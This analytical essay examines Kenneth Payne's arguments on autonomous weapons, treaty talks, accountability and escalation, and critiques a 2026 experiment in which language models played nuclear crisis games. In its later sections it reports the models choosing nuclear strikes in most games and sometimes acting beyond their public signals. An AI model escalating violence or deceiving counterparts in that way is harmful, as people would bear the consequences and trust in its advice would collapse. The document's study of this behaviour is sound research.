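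Payne completes his case against a ban with the security dilemma, in which one state arms because it fears a rival, the rival sees this and arms too, and both end up less secure. He believes the United States and China have begun such a race in AI. Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile. Payne accepts this but replies that AI may still greatly increase fighting power, and that nobody knows by how much or who will be better at using it. He expects less scrupulous states to push others to be more permissive than they would like.

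A security dilemma is also a reason to want a treaty, since both sides would be safer if both held back. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 despite deep distrust, partly because each could count the other's silos by satellite. Payne's argument therefore depends heavily on his premise about cheating, which is the point supporters of a treaty are least able to answer.

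Campaigners have a better reply about what armies would have to give up under a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2020) proposed a mixture of prohibitions and duties to keep meaningful human control over force, which is narrower than the hope "to ban AI from conflict" that the Hurst summary attributes to the campaign. The ICRC wants to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict, and those aimed at people. It would restrict the rest by target, place and duration, and require effective human supervision. An army might give up unpredictable weapons fairly willingly, because they endanger their owner. Payne's pessimism is more convincing for weapons that target soldiers, because giving those up would be a real sacrifice.

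### Where the treaty talks stand

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. An expert group spent three years on the subject and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, its chair told a UN preparatory meeting. In November the members met in Geneva to decide what to do next. Nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate binding rules, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

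They did not get them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions" and "restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all three words, and by half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) gives a similar account of the outcome. States will try to elaborate a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. The Swiss foreign ministry called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

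Payne's forecast has held up so far. The talks broke down over whether to negotiate at all, so they hardly tested his premises about defining the weapons and catching cheats. According to ABC News, Russia and the United States resisted because they wanted more freedom to develop the weapons, which fits Payne's premise about military advantage. The majority could still write a treaty outside these talks, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties.

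After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to switching the weapon on.

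### Who answers for a wrongful killing

Payne told the Carnegie Council that commanders and subordinates in a human army share responsibility, because commanders must give lawful orders and subordinates must refuse unlawful ones. A warbot may be unable to refuse, and nobody can put it on trial. Payne also doubts that the field commander should answer for a warbot's unexpected actions, since a commander who takes a weapon out of its box and follows the instructions is not an expert in machine learning. He looks instead to the companies that build such weapons and the governments that buy them, and ultimately to elected representatives, who decide how much to entrust to machines.

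The ICRC is much stricter with commanders. It holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Anyone who launches an autonomous weapon must first ensure that every strike it could carry out, throughout its area and period of operation, would be lawful. On this view, a commander who cannot predict the weapon well enough should not launch it, and so cannot use ignorance of its software as a defence.

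Moving responsibility to companies would also require changes in the law, at least in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) that a maker of military equipment is generally not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about. Even making a company pay damages is not the same as convicting someone of a war crime.

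It would be sensible to hold commanders responsible for where and when they launch a warbot, and companies and governments responsible for faults that no commander could have found. In the case of the soldier shot with his hands up, investigators would need to know whether the warbot failed to recognize the surrender or recognized it and fired anyway. Payne wants machines that can give a coherent account of why they acted. But that account may be false, so investigators would also need records of what the warbot's sensors detected and how its software classified the soldier.

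## How intelligent machines might escalate a crisis

Escalation is a rise in the violence or scope of a conflict. Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, pictured it in 1965 as a ladder of 44 rungs, with all-out nuclear war at the top. Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by making it fear the consequences. This requires a government to make its meaning clear and guess fairly well how the other side will respond. Payne told the Carnegie Council that rapid technical change makes both harder, although he expected nuclear deterrence to survive.

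One of Payne's examples is an attack by one robot on another. If a drone sinks a crewed ship, the victim's government will probably retaliate, but nobody knows what it would do if the ship had no one on board. He suspected that it would feel less provoked. An incident in June 2019 supports him. Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing perhaps 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a government that counts on such restraint may attack more robots and eventually hit one whose owner cares more than it expected.

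Payne thought AI might help an enemy find a small nuclear power's few submarines or launchers. A government that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire them early in a crisis, or to let local commanders fire them without permission. It would have the same reason if it mistakenly believed that the enemy's search technology worked.

### The RAND wargame

*I, Warbot* draws evidence about machines and escalation from a wargame by the American research institute RAND, which Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. As Payne recalled it for the Carnegie Council, the game set the United States and its allies against China in a crisis in East Asia. The players were all human, but they were told to imagine that both sides had autonomous systems working at the strategic level, with a different mix of human and machine control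 on each side. They were unsure of the enemy's mix. Payne remembered that players assumed the enemy left more to its machines, and so felt pressure to escalate first.

According to RAND's summary, however, the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different remedies. If speed is the problem, a government can slow its own machines down, but if the problem is fear of the enemy's machines, that helps only if the enemy can see it, and a software setting is hard to see. RAND's version deserves more weight because Payne qualified his with "if I remember rightly".

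RAND also found that players changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to signal resolve. It concluded that crewed weapons may deter better than uncrewed ones because an attacker has to kill someone to get past a crew, which fits Payne's guess about robots. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. The game contained no machines, so it could not test this, and it is better evidence of how people respond to an imagined automated enemy than of how a real one would behave. RAND calls the study exploratory, and it covers only conventional conflict.

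### The Universal Schelling Machine

Before the book, Payne had considered how a state might use autonomy as a threat. In his essay *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2019), he imagined a "Universal Schelling Machine" that fights alone or in a team with humans and can escalate a confrontation by itself, because a human would be too slow. The name refers to Thomas Schelling, the economist who applied bargaining theory to nuclear strategy.

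Schelling's problem was that a threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe, because no sane leader would choose to start one. He suggested that a leader could make a "threat that leaves something to chance", like someone who dances near a cliff edge while roped to a rival. A leader could also give up the ability to back down, like a teenager playing chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the car in view of the other driver.

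Payne's machine combines two ways of deterring an enemy. Its owner cannot predict what it will do, which leaves the outcome partly to chance, and can no longer stop it, like a driver in a game of chicken who has thrown away the steering wheel. An enemy ought to hesitate before provoking such a machine. However, the enemy may have switched on a machine of its own, and since neither machine feels fear, Payne could not say at what point one of them would give way.

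Another weakness of the idea is that a threat works only if the opponent believes that backing down will end the danger, and nobody can promise that on behalf of a machine they neither understand nor control. Payne's own example is a driverless car that Jaguar Land Rover designed with cartoon eyes that turn towards pedestrians. The car will always stop, but if pedestrians were sure of that they would step out constantly, so the eyes create a useful doubt. The doubt works because anyone who stays on the pavement is safe, but a state that backs down from a Universal Schelling Machine can't be sure it will be.

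In the book, Payne is more interested in teams where a human still makes the strategy. The usual model is centaur chess, in which a player consults a computer before each move. Hoffman traces the idea to the former world champion Garry Kasparov. By Hoffman's account, Payne hopes such teams will do well because strategy allows more time for discussion than tactics does. He also fears commanders may be reluctant to accept a machine's advice or work with it productively.

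Leaders seem just as likely to trust a machine too much. A president who has had good advice from a machine in ten small crises may not check its advice in the eleventh. After a sudden strike, the enemy must also decide whether the leader wanted war, gave in to a machine's recommendation or had no say, and the sensible response is different in each case. Hoffman praised the chapter on human-machine teams but found its speculations inconclusive, and he reports that Payne wanted far more study of the subject.

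Payne's hope also depends on strategy staying slow. *AI as Strategist* raises the possibility of AI agents trading dozens of moves a day while human decision-makers watch helplessly. The article bases this on a small number of tests with a few models, and describes its evidence as anecdotal.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In February 2026, Payne published *AI Arms and Influence*, a paper that reuses the title of the 2019 essay. It describes an experiment in which language models made all the decisions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

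The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha has more nuclear weapons and Beta has the larger army. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options described in words, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne numbered the options from −95 to 1,000 for scoring but did not show the models these numbers.

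The side that chose the higher rung gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Any nuclear step, even an announcement that nuclear weapons were "under consideration", carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident that pushed the action up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one.

Payne recorded tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 per cent. In 16 games, or 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic attack, the kind that destroys cities. No model chose any of the eight options from a symbolic concession to surrender. The mildest option chosen was "Return to Start Line", which models used 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time. Payne describes this as a record without accommodation or withdrawal,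 which is slightly too strong, because an invader who chose "Return to Start Line" would be withdrawing its forces to where they were before the crisis.

Nuclear pressure rarely made an opponent back down, by any of the reported figures. After actions at any nuclear level, including mere signals, opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time. For actions that Payne classed as nuclear use, the figure is 18 per cent in the main text and 14 per cent (four cases out of 28) in an appendix. Payne's short article for King's, *Shall we play a game?* (2026), wrongly gives 25 per cent as the figure for tactical nuclear use.

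The models had different styles. At low levels of violence, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time, but in the middle of the ladder it went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 mostly announced restraint and practised it, and its opponents learned to take advantage. Deadlines then reversed the results, as the wins in games between different models show:

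| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The numbers are small, but the reversal is probably not luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3 per cent of the time. It is less certain that the deadline caused the reversal, because no scenario appears in both columns, and two of the four deadline scenarios also told players that they faced annihilation or the overthrow of their government. Payne acknowledges this problem, and an appendix mentions earlier rounds in which GPT-5.2 held back in the annihilation scenario when no deadline was enforced. Those rounds support his explanation, but his list of open-ended games does not include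 them.

### The end of one game

In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played states that each believed the other wanted to overthrow its government. The game would end after turn 20, and GPT-5.2 was losing territory.

On turn 17, GPT-5.2 announced that it would move tactical nuclear weapons forward, and did so. On turn 18, it signalled a nuclear threat against Gemini's forces but launched a full-scale conventional assault. Payne calls this "passive", which makes sense only on an escalation ladder that goes up to nuclear war. On turn 19, Gemini predicted another conventional attack, reasoning that GPT-5.2 feared Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". An accident then escalated the strikes by three rungs to an attack on the capital and population centres, and the game ended.

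Payne reads this as a model exploiting its reputation for bluffing. But GPT-5.2's signal on turn 19 matched the action it chose. Gemini could not have known this, because under the rules in the appendix each side saw the other's signal only on the next turn. That rule and Gemini's bad forecast contributed more to the surprise than any deceit on that turn. Human advisers make such forecasts too. Payne told the Carnegie Council that during the Cuban Missile Crisis, General Curtis LeMay urged President Kennedy to invade Cuba and, when Kennedy asked how the Soviet leader would respond, said he would do nothing.

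### How far the rules decided the result

The tournament reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident. Some of the paper's footnotes still list GPT-5.2's two cases as deliberate.

The effect of accidents on the 95 per cent figure is harder to judge. There were 46 accidents across 18 games, and an accident of three rungs could turn the forward deployment of nuclear weapons into a nuclear strike. Payne does not report how many games would still count without the accidents. The figure also seems to include every action numbered 450 or above. Threats against cities are numbered 850 and 950, so a model that only made threats would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Three times, models made such threats before anyone had used one. Even if nobody went on to use one in any of those games, 17 of the 21 games would still count.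 Models also explained at length why they were choosing nuclear strikes, so accidents and the counting method probably inflate the figure but do not fully explain it.

The game's victory conditions matter more. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a concession lost ground unless the opponent conceded at least as much. Threats against cities counted for little until someone had used a nuclear weapon, which rewarded using one. The game recognised mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A model could therefore devastate its opponent's cities, reach five points and win before any retaliation, whereas real leaders hold back largely because they expect retaliation.

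Payne's instructions also pushed the models toward escalation. In the first-strike scenario, he told players that "Success requires decisive nuclear action". He described Beta's leader as unpredictable and intuitive "with bravado", and when Gemini played Beta, it wrote about its image of "unpredictable bravado". Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. This is a good answer about the differences between models, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them escalated.

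### Models, texts or goals

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to calling such experiments wargames because games between language models produce data about the models rather than about human judgement. In a wargame, which they see as a way of studying that judgement, the players bring professional habits, private beliefs and attitudes to risk, and can discuss their reasons afterwards.

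Payne concedes much of this. He writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, that his scenarios are artificial, and that 21 games are too few for strong statistical confidence in every finding. He wants to understand the models because they are starting to advise human strategists, and he thinks they can teach us about people only after researchers have checked where their reasoning resembles ours. But he doesn't always keep to that limit in his paper. He treats GPT-5.2's defeats, despite its larger nuclear arsenal, as a challenge to the theory that material power decides contests between states. Panda and Reddie's objection seems decisive there, since a theory about states can be true even if a language model loses a game.

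Payne's tournament had no human comparison, which would help in interpreting its results. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave 107 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their decisions with those of language models. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and were sensitive to changes in the scenario. The experts did not play under Payne's rules, so we don't know how many of them would have used nuclear weapons in his tournament.

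Panda and Reddie trace the models' escalation to their training texts. The classics of nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials express their doubts in private, so those doubts don't appear in the training texts. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about restraint, partly so that future models can be trained on it.

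This is plausible, but it cannot easily explain why GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with a deadline, since its training texts were the same either way. Payne suspects that a later stage of training, in which human raters reward the answers they prefer, gave GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint that no longer held when restraint meant certain defeat. Panda and Reddie endorse his hypothesis but reverse it, describing this training as a source of escalation.

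League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, offer a simpler explanation. They work at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and simulated their own crisis over a disputed border between two nuclear-armed AI players, Red and Blue. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. When League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when Red had an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

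League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so League and Dawson do not know which difference mattered. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single fixed model, varying only the goals and the form of the moves. If they are right about goals, the results of Payne's tournament depended more on the design of his game than on the models. That would not make the models safe to consult, because a government that asks a machine for advice in a crisis will normally tell it the government's goals.

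All three models in Payne's games are now out of date, and he left open whether newer versions would behave the same way. A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), tests frontier models on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as on escalation. Payne's games were all in English, but *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that some models recommend a strike far less often when the question is in Japanese.
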